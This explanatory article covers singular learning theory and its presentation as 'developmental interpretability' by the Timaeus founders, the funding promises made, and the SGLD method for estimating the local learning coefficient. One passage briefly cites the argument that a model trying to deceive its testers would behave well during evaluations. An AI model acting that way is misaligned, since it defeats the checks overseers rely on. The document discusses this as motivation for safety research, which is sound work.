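# Singular learning theory as developmental interpretability: how a mathematical theory was presented as near-term AI safety research

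## What is singular learning theory, and how did it reach AI safety?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of Bayesian statistics. It describes how a model learns from data when many different settings of its internal numbers produce the same behaviour, as is normal in a neural network. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with his students and collaborators over roughly two decades, and for most of that time few people outside Japan worked on it. In 2023 a small group around Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Jesse Hoogland, who had studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam, began to present SLT as a foundation for AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. They named their programme developmental interpretability and founded a non-profit, Timaeus, to pursue it. Timaeus merged into a larger organisation,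 Resolution, in 2026.

Watanabe's proofs draw on algebraic geometry, which has put many readers off. The central idea needs much less: a notion of volume, and logarithms.

### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Once these are fixed, the network turns an input, such as the opening of a sentence, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The loss measures how bad those outputs are on average. For a model that outputs probabilities, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, averaged over the data. In the loss landscape, each location is one setting of the parameters and the height there is the loss, so good settings lie at the bottom of valleys.

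Developers nearly always look for a valley by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which produces a single setting of the parameters. They start from random parameters, compute the loss on a small batch of examples, adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers that loss, and repeat this a great many times.

A Bayesian statistician assigns probabilities to all the settings instead of choosing one. She starts with a prior distribution and updates it as data come in, so that settings which made the observed data likely gain probability and the others lose it. The updated distribution is called the posterior. After n examples, the posterior weight of a setting with average loss L per example is its prior weight times e^(−nL), rescaled so that the weights add up to one. Small differences in loss therefore compound. If one setting's loss is 0.01 higher per example than another's,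 its weight relative to the other shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 after 100 examples and about 22,000 after 1,000.

SLT's theorems are about the Bayesian posterior, but large networks are trained with SGD, which doesn't compute one. In a September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland said his group treats SGD as if it were the idealised Bayesian process, derives predictions, and then tests them on networks trained with SGD. In May 2024, on episode 31 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Murfet called the move from Bayesian learning to SGD "not a theoretically justified step at this point". The approach depends on the two processes being similar, which has to be tested by experiment.

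### Why counting parameters fails

A coin of unknown bias has one parameter, the chance of heads. If the coin is close to fair, 100 tosses leave a band of plausible values reaching about 0.05 either side of the observed frequency, and 10,000 tosses reduce that to about 0.005. The width of the band shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses. If a model has d parameters that all behave this way, its posterior after n observations approaches a d-dimensional bell curve whose width in every direction shrinks as 1/√n, so the volume of the plausible region shrinks as n^(−d/2).

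That loss of volume counts against the model, because a Bayesian judges a whole model by averaging its fit to the data over the entire prior. If the good settings fill only a small part of the space, they add little to that average. The two dominant terms in the negative logarithm of the average are n times the loss of the best setting and (d/2) log n, with natural logarithms here and throughout. Statisticians call their sum the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Hoogland's January 2023 exposition, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, presents the BIC as a formal Occam's razor, under which a simpler model can win despite fitting worse.

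The formula adds a penalty of half of log n for each parameter, whatever that parameter does. This is sensible for a coin flip or a linear regression. For a network with a billion parameters and a million training examples, the penalty is about 6.9 billion, while the total loss on the data might be a few million. Taken at face value, the formula implies that nobody should ever use such a network.

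Murfet explained on AXRP that the bell curve depends on two conditions. Different parameter settings must give different models, and any slight change to the parameters must change the model's predictions. (Technically, the second condition means that the Fisher information matrix does not vanish in any direction.) Statisticians call a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it fails at least one.

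Neural networks break them in ways that are easy to check. A common building block, the ReLU unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If you double the weights going into such a unit and halve the weights coming out, the network computes the same function as before. And if a unit outputs zero for every input it receives, you can set the weights coming out of it to anything without changing what the network computes. The literature uses "degeneracy" to mean directions like these, along which the parameters can move with little or no change in loss.

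SLT is interesting because the degeneracy differs from place to place in parameter space. The doubling-and-halving trick alone would be easy to correct for. Every ReLU network of a given design has the same number of such symmetries, so one could subtract them from d and count as before. Filan raised this possibility, and Murfet agreed that symmetries of that sort would be a boring technicality. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2024), which comes from outside SLT, also notes that the amount of redundancy varies across parameter space, and that this is less well known than the fact that many settings of a ReLU network give the same function.

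In a 2023 discussion of the post *My impression of singular learning theory* on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, a commenter used a two-parameter example to illustrate this geometry. The model multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx, and the right answer is always zero. The loss is then a²b², which is zero whenever a or b is zero. The perfect settings therefore form two lines that cross at the origin. Everywhere else on the lines there is one free direction. At the origin there are two, but moving along both at once leaves the set of perfect settings. No bell curve fits this shape, and the number of free parameters has no single value.

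### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces the count of parameters with a measurement of volume. Pick a setting at the bottom of a valley and a small tolerance ε. Collect all the nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε, and write V(ε) for the volume they fill. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does V, and for the models the theory covers it shrinks like a power:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

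The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which mathematicians also call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many settings are nearly as good as the best one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that writing down this definition requires only calculus. Algebraic geometry is needed to compute λ for a particular model.

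λ can be worked out by hand for two cases with one parameter w. If the excess loss is w², the settings within tolerance satisfy w² < ε, so w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 long and the second is 0.2. Cutting the tolerance by a further factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval a hundredfold but the second only tenfold. Both cases have one parameter and a single lowest point, but λ is smaller for w⁴ because the loss is flatter around that point.

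For regular models with several parameters, λ gives the classical penalty. If the excess loss is a sum of d squares, the settings within tolerance fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ equals d/2. Murfet's example was a model with ten parameters whose loss involves only eight squares. The other two parameters don't affect the loss, so λ is 8/2, or 4, where the classical count would give 5. In the crossing-lines model, the area within tolerance inside the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε times (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent is 1/2, although the model has two parameters and a regular model of that size would have λ = 1. At a tolerance of 0.0001, about 5.6 per cent of the square is within tolerance, compared with 0.008 per cent for a regular loss a² + b².

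The logarithm in that area comes from the point where the two lines cross, at the origin. Commenters on LessWrong took the example to show that SLT singles out the origin among all the perfect settings. It does, but only weakly, because λ is 1/2 everywhere on the two lines and the neighbourhood of the origin outweighs other neighbourhoods on the lines only by a factor that grows like log n.

λ measures how fast a valley narrows as the tolerance for excess loss shrinks, not how wide the valley is, and Hoogland warned in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that the picture of broad basins can mislead. A valley with excess loss w²/10,000 is a hundred times wider than one with excess loss w², yet λ is 1/2 for both. The wider of these two valleys is also wider than the w⁴ valley at every tolerance above one in a hundred million, even though the w⁴ valley has a lower λ. Below that tolerance,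 the w⁴ valley is wider. λ describes the limit of small tolerance, and how small the tolerance must be for that limit to apply depends on constants that λ leaves out.

Because degeneracy varies across the landscape, one can define a separate coefficient for the region around each setting. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) made this local version explicit and gave a way to estimate it in networks far too large for exact calculation. Before that, Murfet told AXRP, progress often meant having one PhD student work out the coefficient of one model.

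### Free energy and phase transitions

Why should the volume of nearly optimal settings matter to learning? Go back to the posterior weight e^(−nL). A setting whose loss exceeds the local minimum by 1/n loses a factor of only 2.7 against the best setting. One that exceeds it by 10/n loses a factor of 22,000. So after n examples the posterior draws a fairly sharp line at a tolerance of about 1/n, and the total weight of a valley is roughly e^(−nL), with L now the loss at its bottom, times the volume of settings within 1/n of the bottom. By the definition of λ that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of the total weight is the valley's free energy, a term from physics, and to leading order it is

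F ≈ nL + λ log n

This is Watanabe's free energy formula. The valley with the lowest F holds the most posterior probability. The first term favours accuracy and the second penalises complexity, as in the BIC, except that λ replaces d/2 and can differ between valleys. Complexity can therefore affect which valley has the lowest F in a singular model, but not in a regular one, where the coefficient is d/2 for every valley.

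Suppose a network can do its task in two ways. Solution A is a crude rule with 0.01 more loss per example but λ = 2. Solution B is more exact and has λ = 10. A's free energy includes an extra 0.01n, and B's includes an extra 8 log n. The logarithmic term is much larger at first, but it grows slowly, while A's extra loss grows in proportion to the data. The two terms are equal at n ≈ 7,100, beyond which B has the lower free energy.

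| Examples seen (n) | Extra cost of A: 0.01n | Extra cost of B: 8 log n | Posterior odds, to leading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 55.3 | A, by more than 10^19 to 1 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 69.6 | A, by about 15,000 to 1 |
| 7,100 | 71 | 70.9 | roughly even |
| 8,000 | 80 | 71.9 | B, by about 3,300 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 73.7 | B, by more than 10^11 to 1 |

Between 6,000 and 8,000 examples, the odds go from overwhelmingly favoring one region to overwhelmingly favoring the other. Only the amount of data changes, including at the crossover near 7,100. SLT uses the term phase transition for such a shift of the posterior from one region of parameters to another as the data grow. When the shift follows from the free energy formula, it goes from the simpler, less accurate region to the more complex, more accurate one. The mathematician Liam Carroll, who had recently completed a master's degree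 under Murfet, works through cases of this kind in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (2023), where settings that are not the most accurate hold most of the posterior at a finite n because their λ is lower. If two regions fit equally well, there is no crossover, and the one with the lower λ remains favored however much data is added.

This appealed to people who worry about AI systems changing their behaviour abruptly, probably because it describes mathematically how a learner can keep one kind of solution for a long time and then drop it for a qualitatively different one. The account has limits even without considering SGD. The formula applies to large n and omits smaller terms, namely constants and a log log n term that appears at places like the crossing of the two lines. Murfet conceded to AXRP that these terms could in principle hide the predicted jumps altogether, and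 said that about a year earlier, in 2023, his own group had doubted whether the jumps would appear even in toy systems. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also argues that SLT's predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss and need generalising before they fit real networks. There is a separate dispute about whether any of this explains why large networks perform well on data they have never seen.

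### From Watanabe's books to Berkeley

Watanabe published the first main results in book form in 2009, as *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. The reading list in the lecture slides *Intro LL workshop* adds a 2013 paper on the "widely applicable Bayesian information criterion" and a second textbook from 2018. The criterion extends the BIC to singular models, and Murfet says that working statisticians use it widely. Neural networks were among the theory's original motivations, but most of the exact results concern other models, such as matrix factorisation and certain graphical models. Deep networks with non-linear units remained largely beyond exact analysis.

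Murfet had spent his career on algebraic geometry and logic. By his account, he became convinced that deep learning had deep scientific content because of the game-playing program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how networks improve regularly with size and data. He opened Watanabe's 2009 book, decided that its claim of a link between geometry and statistics could not be true, closed it, and came back later. By October 2021 he had supervised Carroll's master's thesis on phase transitions in neural networks. Carroll lists the thesis on his research page, *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*. Murfet had also founded metauni, an online learning community that hosted hundreds of seminars, including some on SLT.

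The link to AI safety came from outside the field, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, wrote to Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want of it. Murfet did not answer the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet replied that SLT was probably not useful for alignment at all. The parts of the alignment literature that made sense to him as a mathematician seemed far from statistics.

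Murfet changed his mind for reasons that were only partly technical. He had read the cyberneticist Norbert Wiener on the control of machines and thought the problem serious but not pressing, since AI did not work. Once he believed it would work, he found it hard to go on with pure mathematics as before, because machines might soon do the same work for a few cents of electricity. The technical part was an analogy with developmental biology. If networks acquire their structure in stages, and SLT's phases and transitions describe those stages, the theory might help people follow how that structure forms. Murfet wrote the idea up as a plan titled "SLT for Alignment", which grew out of the metauni seminars. Hoogland later credited him in AXRP's episode *38.2* (2024), saying that Murfet "really put forth this agenda of applying SLT to alignment".

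Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel took the theory to a wider audience. Hoogland posted his introduction on LessWrong on 18 January 2023, and it became part of a sequence, *Singular Learning Theory*, which drew on the metauni seminar and included an interview with Murfet. The sequence described SLT as a framework of "great promise for the mathematical foundations of modern machine learning". In June, Carroll followed with a more technical series based on his thesis. Murfet edited it, and the Long Term Future Fund, which finances work on reducing catastrophic risks, supported it with a grant. Carroll was more cautious, writing in the opening post, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, that Watanabe had rigorously proved the core theorems, but that their implications for modern deep learning, and any use for alignment, were "still speculative".

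Carroll wrote the series as preparation for a two-week meeting that began on 19 June 2023. The announcement on LessWrong, *Singularities against the Singularity*, invited anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree and suggested that the work might produce new, scalable tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The first week consisted of online tutorials, with lectures on thermodynamics, catastrophe theory and algebraic geometry as well as SLT. In the second week, participants met at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley for a programme built around "toy models of superposition", very small networks that researchers use to study how a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The listed speakers included Murfet, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, the Melbourne statistician Susan Wei and Shaowei Lin, one of the few people outside Watanabe's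 circle with a doctorate in the subject. In the official announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) described the theory as highly relevant to understanding large networks, but added that understanding the knowledge inside an AI system, and how it forms, would not solve alignment on its own.

About 40 people attended in person and about 140 took part online, according to the funding proposal that the organisers posted soon afterwards on Manifund, a site where donors pick projects to support. Murfet's field had consisted of Watanabe's group and a handful of others, but now alignment researchers were spending a week hearing about it. Filan was one of them. When he first met Hoogland, he knew him as someone interested in a "weird math theory" and wished him well. Some months later, by Filan's own half-joking account, everyone in his part of the field was talking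 about it.

According to *Announcing Timaeus* (Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), the summit's organisers started planning their organisation, Timaeus, that same June. In July they published the research agenda that the summit had produced, under the name of developmental interpretability.

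## What did developmental interpretability promise in 2023?

Most interpretability research studies networks that have already been trained. In mechanistic interpretability, the best-known branch, researchers look for features, which are the things a network's internal activity represents, and circuits, which are groups of units that carry out a step of the computation. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), posted on LessWrong on 12 July, proposed studying this structure as it forms. The agenda took its name from developmental biology, which explains an animal's body by tracing its growth from the embryo. Its central claim was that structure in a network forms through phase transitions during training. If so, researchers could study the transitions one at a time instead of analyzing the whole trained network at once.

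One of their two motivating examples was the induction head, a component of language models that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter". Earlier research had found that induction heads form during a short stretch of training, when the model also abruptly gets better at using earlier text. The other example was the toy model of superposition studied at the Berkeley meeting.

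### Saphra's precedent

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged in their first footnote that watching a network during training was not a new idea, and credited Naomi Saphra. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay published in The Gradient earlier in 2023, Saphra complained that researchers looked only at a model's final state and then told plausible stories about what its parts were for. A part might be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, and nobody could tell that from the final model.

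Saphra and her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that behaved differently on new data. They couldn't tell from the finished models alone whether the clusters were separate outcomes or one was a stage on the way to the other. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, helped to settle this. Models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others crossed over to the better one. She advised running any analysis of a trained model on several checkpoints as well, but didn't think this was enough by itself, because claims about causes still need interventions.

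Bogdan Ionut Cirstea quoted this advice in a comment on the July post, and Hoogland replied that his group differed mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions "as described by SLT". The first stage of their work would mostly involve studying checkpoints, as Saphra had recommended. So SLT had to supply most of what was new. If its transitions turned out to be a poor guide to structure, the group would be left with good advice that Saphra had already given. She was still giving it in September 2025, when she told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent".

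### Why phase transitions?

Hoogland and colleagues first observed that abrupt changes happen in training. Besides their two main examples, they cited work on how the game-playing program AlphaZero acquires chess concepts and on networks that learn in visible steps. They also thought the changes would be easy to find. In physics, some measurable quantities grow without limit at certain phase transitions, and SLT provides two quantities to watch: the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation, which reflects how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. They admitted they did not know how to invent finer measures or what kind of mathematical object the emerging structure was.

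Their remaining reason was universality, the idea that different networks develop similar parts. Interpretability needs this, just as a science of mice is possible only because individual mice, though different, all have the same organs in the same arrangement. There is a precedent in physics, where very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition.

The agenda had a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, researchers would detect when a network's structure changes, trace the change to some of the weights, and work out how it fits with the existing structure. Safety testers would then know when and where to look. The ambitious version drew on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that lets one read certain simple programs as a record of the steps that built them. Hoogland and colleagues hoped that the sequence of phase transitions might be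 such a record for a neural network. They could cite only preliminary work in this direction, on a different class of learning machines.

### Two meanings of "phase transition"

The argument used "phase transition" both for a change in the posterior, which is what the term means in SLT, and for what sometimes happens in SGD training, when the loss stays flat for a while and then drops. SGD has no posterior, because it moves a single setting of the parameters through the loss landscape.

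Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that transitions during SGD training and transitions in the posterior are "a priori different kinds of transitions". They noted that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle, which is what one SGD run resembles. They nevertheless conjectured that most of the abrupt changes described in the deep learning literature are phase transitions in SLT's sense. They expected the two kinds to be related because the geometry of the loss landscape governs both the path of SGD and the shifts of the posterior. They had checked the relationship by hand in the toy model of superposition and planned to test it more widely.

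In 2023, proponents of developmental interpretability asserted without qualification that phase transitions occur in training, that they are easy to find and that their relevance to alignment "is clear". But they described as a "working hypothesis" the claim that enough structure forms in these transitions to make them a useful basis for interpretability.

In October, a commenter on van Wingerden and colleagues' announcement of Timaeus questioned the conjecture, asking whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks larger than toy models. Many loss curves are S-shaped, but that shape can also arise when several components have to develop together and each is of little use without the others. The commenter suspected that this explained induction heads.

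Murfet answered by separating dynamical transitions, which happen to an SGD run, from Bayesian ones, which happen to the posterior. He agreed that the link between them was not obvious, but said that SLT provides one. If SGD lingers near setting A and then moves to setting B, where the loss is lower, one can ask whether a Bayesian transition from A to B underlies the move. The free energy formula allows such a transition if B also has the higher learning coefficient, because the posterior can then favour the simpler A until enough data accumulate. If B's coefficient is equal or lower, the posterior favours B from the start and no transition occurs. So Murfet said that for large n, the only real obstruction is that B's local learning coefficient has to be higher than A's, and researchers can estimate both.

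This test is lenient because any two points in the landscape pass if the later one is both more accurate and more complex, however many steps SGD took between them. Passing also doesn't explain why SGD moved when it did. Murfet himself wrote that Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy size were "not established yet", though he thought one could be "reasonably confident they exist".

His answer also weakened part of the July argument, though he didn't say so. He described the Bayesian transition as first-order, the kind in which one state overtakes another, as when water boils. In July the group had relied on second-order transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism as it is heated, to argue that transitions would be easy to detect and universal. Second-order transitions characteristically involve quantities that grow without limit and laws that different materials share, but first-order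 transitions generally do not. If the transitions behind learning are first-order, researchers can still look for changes in the learning coefficient, but they need another reason to hope that different networks develop alike.

### What would detection be good for?

Many proposals for aligning advanced AI depend on being able to see inside a model, for instance to check whether it has worked out an honest answer and then disguised it. Hoogland and colleagues argued that checking inputs and outputs would not be enough, as people who verify software already know. They hoped that watching transitions would help reveal what was happening inside a model. "In the ideal scenario", they wrote, developers could step in to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or abort training when they detected such a transition.

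John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the case for developmental interpretability was stronger than its proponents had claimed. He argued in the comments that a network changes slowly while it stays within one phase, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. This extrapolation fails at a phase transition. He therefore thought transitions mattered most for safety, whether or not most of the network's knowledge formed in them.

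Wentworth called this version hand-wavy, but it does make the programme less dependent on how common transitions are. It also depends on their being sudden, which the agenda's own definition doesn't guarantee. In February 2024 Timaeus reported that the transitions it had found in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps", and began to speak of developmental stages instead. A slow stage is the case that Wentworth thought an outside observer could handle anyway. (This seems optimistic, since the observer would have to be measuring the right behaviour.)

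Mikhail Samin asked whether anyone could predict a transition before it happened. He was thinking of grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns the general rule. Samin suspected that the network builds the machinery for the rule over a long period, while that machinery has little visible effect, so researchers who notice only the sudden improvement miss most of the process.

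Murfet found this reasonable but had no strong opinion. He replied that performance lags behind the transition, and that in the group's limited experience with toy models, the learning coefficient gave an earlier sign of the transition. He did not know whether the sign came early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. He guessed that researchers wouldn't need to catch it that early, because the information required to understand it would be present at the transition itself.

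That is a fair answer for a scientist who wants to explain what formed, but a developer who wants to stop training before a dangerous capability exists needs advance warning, and Murfet had no evidence yet that the learning coefficient could provide it. Samin had also asked whether such foresight would help people build more capable AI. Murfet did not address that question in the reply.

### Four ways to fail

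Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which the agenda could fail:

- Transitions might be too infrequent. Induction heads might form in one while nearly everything else accumulates gradually.
- They might be too frequent, happening almost constantly in some of the weights, with no good way to pick out the ones that matter.
- They might be too large. If a transition involves most of the network, understanding it is as hard as understanding the network.
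- The structures that form might be too isolated from each other to add up to an account of the final model.

They gave evidence on only one of these, the size of transitions. Networks can learn well even when training can change their parameters only within a space of very few dimensions, and they often keep working after researchers prune many of their weights. Both findings suggest that learning is in some sense local. The first is weaker evidence than it appears, because a single direction in parameter space can involve every weight.

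In October a commenter on the Timaeus announcement worried that transitions would be so common that detectors would fire all the time. Murfet expected transitions to come in a range of sizes, with the small ones too hard to detect to overwhelm anyone. But he said the approach could also fail if there were a few big transitions, visible without any new theory, and everything relevant to alignment happened in much smaller ones that would take a great deal of computing power or much better ideas to find.

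The group set no numerical threshold for any of these conditions. It did not say, for example, what share of a network's structure would have to form gradually before it gave up on transitions, so the decision would rest on its own judgement. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, who later reviewed the agenda favourably, was not convinced that transitions should be central to it.

### The promises with dates

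The plan had two phases. In the first, planned to last six months, the group would assemble a library of transitions and analyse each with existing tools. It would complete the work on the toy model of superposition, do the same for induction heads, and then move on to other networks whose internal structure was already partly known. At each transition it would try to sort the weights into those that change abruptly, those that drive the change and those that play no part, and then compare the results with the structures in the finished network. It planned to publish this work as papers. In the second phase, for which it gave no length, the group would develop new measuring tools.

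The group asked for money for the first phase on Manifund, in bolder terms than it had used on LessWrong. The LessWrong post had said that after six months there should be a clear idea of "whether developmental interpretability has legs". The Manifund application also described the project as a way to assess viability, but the applicants expected to have enough evidence by then "to confirm" viability. They said they had empirical and theoretical reasons to believe that phase transitions "dominate the training process", a much stronger claim than the working hypothesis that enough structure forms in them. They expected the agenda, if successful, to become a main branch of technical alignment research within a few years.

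They also promised "concrete new techniques for AI alignment within the next two years", a promise that does not appear in the LessWrong post. The proposal doesn't say what would count as a technique, or whether somebody outside the group would have to use it. Manifund (2026) dates the resulting grant of about $143,000 to August 2023. Counting from then, the evidence of viability was due around February 2024 and the techniques around August 2025.

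The six-month project included a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities. The applicants thought this risk "quite low for the next year" and were less sure about the longer term. Hoogland (2026) reviewed the deliverables in the progress and closing reports on his Manifund page. He listed the sorting of weights as still to do and did not mention the assessment. Murfet told AXRP in May 2024 that the group had discussed the trade-off at length and favoured directions it thought safe, but that he did not have a very systematic way to handle the question.

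### The founding of Timaeus

Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus on 22 October 2023. Hoogland was executive director. Van Wingerden, formerly chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel handled strategy and outreach. The version of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum also listed Murfet as research director. Timaeus had two advisers, David Dalrymple and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had helped to fund the Manifund grant. The organization is named after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to regular solids. The founders wrote that Plato was wrong about this, but that the dialogue contained the germ of a good idea about the power of mathematics.

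The announcement was more careful about phase transitions than the Manifund proposal and more ambitious about what would come of them.

| | July agenda (Hoogland and colleagues) | Funding proposal (Manifund) | October announcement (van Wingerden and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of phase transitions | Enough structure forms in them to organise interpretability (working hypothesis) | They "dominate the training process", with details unclear | They "organize learning", but it is "not yet clear how common they are" |
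| First six months | Find out whether the approach works | Gather enough evidence to confirm that it does | A research sprint "to test the assumptions" |
| Use for safety | Show testers when and where to look; ideally, intervene or abort training | New alignment techniques within two years | Evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities, values and behaviours; later, "understanding-based evals" |

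In October, the founders said their approach was a good investment if many of a network's important structures form in phase transitions, and that finding out whether they do was among their top priorities. They did not repeat the two-year deadline, but they did set dates for two smaller commitments. By the end of the research sprint, Timaeus would have "institutional forms" for handling the risk of advancing capabilities, and in late 2024 it aimed to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at the University of Melbourne. When asked in the comments about publishing, the group said it did not publish by default and would decide project by project.

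The phrase "understanding-based evals" was new to the group's promises. In an ordinary safety evaluation, testers give a model tasks and observe what it does. Hubinger had argued that this cannot establish that a model is safe if it may be trying to deceive its testers, because such a model will behave well during the test. He wanted evaluations to test whether developers understand what kind of model their training produced and why, but he conceded that nobody knew how to prove such understanding. Timaeus expected to create evaluations of this kind "over time" but did not describe one. To build them, it would need measurements of a network's internal structure that worked on models of realistic size, and in October 2023 its main candidate was the learning coefficient.

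## How is a network's learning coefficient measured?

Researchers can't compute a real network's learning coefficient directly from the definition, because nobody can measure the volume of a region in a space with millions of dimensions. Edmund Lau of the University of Melbourne and four co-authors, including Murfet, proposed a way to estimate it in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, which first appeared in August 2023 and then at the AISTATS conference in 2025. Their method randomly moves the parameters around near their trained values and measures the average increase in loss. If many nearby settings are nearly optimal, the loss rises little and the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) is low.

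### From excess loss to a coefficient

The estimator uses a softened posterior. If a setting's loss is K higher than that of the best setting nearby, its weight is e^(−nβK) instead of e^(−nK). The number β, which physicists call an inverse temperature, is less than 1, so random draws spread further from the bottom of the valley.

Suppose that the volume within a tolerance ε is proportional to ε^λ, as in the definition. The volume at an excess loss close to ε is then proportional to ε^(λ−1), so a random draw has that excess loss with a probability proportional to

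ε^(λ−1) × e^(−nβε)

The mean of this distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ. The mean is 1/(2nβ) if the excess loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) if it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the same coefficients that came from measuring intervals.

By this argument any β would do. But researchers can compute the loss only on the n examples they have, and it differs by chance from the average over all possible data. Watanabe proved in 2013 that if β is proportional to 1/log n, the estimate is right on average as n grows, provided that the draws really come from the softened posterior. Lau and his co-authors set β to exactly 1/log n:

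LLC estimate = (n / log n) × (mean loss of the sampled settings − loss of the trained setting)

With one million examples, the multiplier n/log n is about 72,400. If the sampled settings have a mean loss 0.002 above that of the trained setting, the LLC estimate is about 145. An error of 0.0001 in either loss changes the estimate by about 7. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation of about 1, an average over a million independently chosen examples is uncertain by about 0.001, which changes the estimate by about 72. Researchers can cancel much of this noise by computing both losses on the same examples.

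### The sampling algorithm

To draw from the softened posterior, Lau and his co-authors used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It resembles ordinary training with noise added. The researcher first picks a batch size, a step size s, and a strength γ for a pull back towards the starting point, which keeps the search in one neighbourhood. The procedure is then:

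1. Start at the trained parameters, w*.
2. Draw a random batch of examples, compute the loss on it at the current parameters w, and record that loss.
3. Change w by (s/2) × [γ(w* − w) − nβ × the gradient of the batch loss], and add to each parameter a random number from a bell curve with variance s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Discard the losses from the early steps, average the rest, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by n/log n.

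The gradient moves w downhill while the noise keeps it from settling. With enough small steps, the chain should visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability under the softened posterior.

An older method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, computes each gradient on the whole data set and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. SGLD does neither, so one step takes roughly as much computation as a training step. Lau and his co-authors' experiments on the linear networks described below each took less than 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. For a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each estimate in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) took about 3.5 hours on an H200 processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. Timaeus distributes an open-source Python package, devinterp, for making these estimates.

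### Tests against known values

Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover this procedure, because it assumes exact draws from a region with a firm boundary. SGLD draws are approximate, and the pull sets only a soft limit on the region. Lau and his co-authors conjectured that the estimate still approaches the LLC for suitable values of γ, but left the proof to later work. The case for the method therefore depends on tests in networks whose coefficients mathematicians have calculated.

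Researchers test methods for measuring the learning coefficient mainly on deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A single matrix can compute anything such a network can, but the network's loss landscape is highly degenerate. The crossing-lines model, with output abx, is the smallest example. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

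In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) noted that the 2023 evidence for the estimates' accuracy came from toy models with two parameters. They used the formula to test the estimates on randomly generated deep linear networks, starting SGLD at parameter settings with the lowest possible loss. The estimates tracked the theoretical values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also compared SGLD with the older Metropolis-adjusted method in a small ReLU network, using data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and the two methods gave almost identical estimates.

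The final version of *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes these tests in detail. Lau and his co-authors tested between 54 and 100 networks in each of six size classes. For the largest networks, they ran each chain for 50,000 steps and kept only the last 5,000. The estimates remained accurate when they first trained a network with SGD and then measured it at the parameters training had reached, which is closer to how the method would be used in practice.

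Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect settings of a network, but the chains in the test started at randomly chosen perfect settings, where the true LLC could be higher. Furman and Lau expected the difference to be small but said they didn't know. The test therefore compared the estimates with a lower bound, as *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) later noted. Hitchcock and Hoogland used newer results in algebraic geometry to build settings with exactly known LLCs. Some were the most degenerate settings a network has, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. The others were more typical and less degenerate, and their LLCs could feasibly be calculated only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters.

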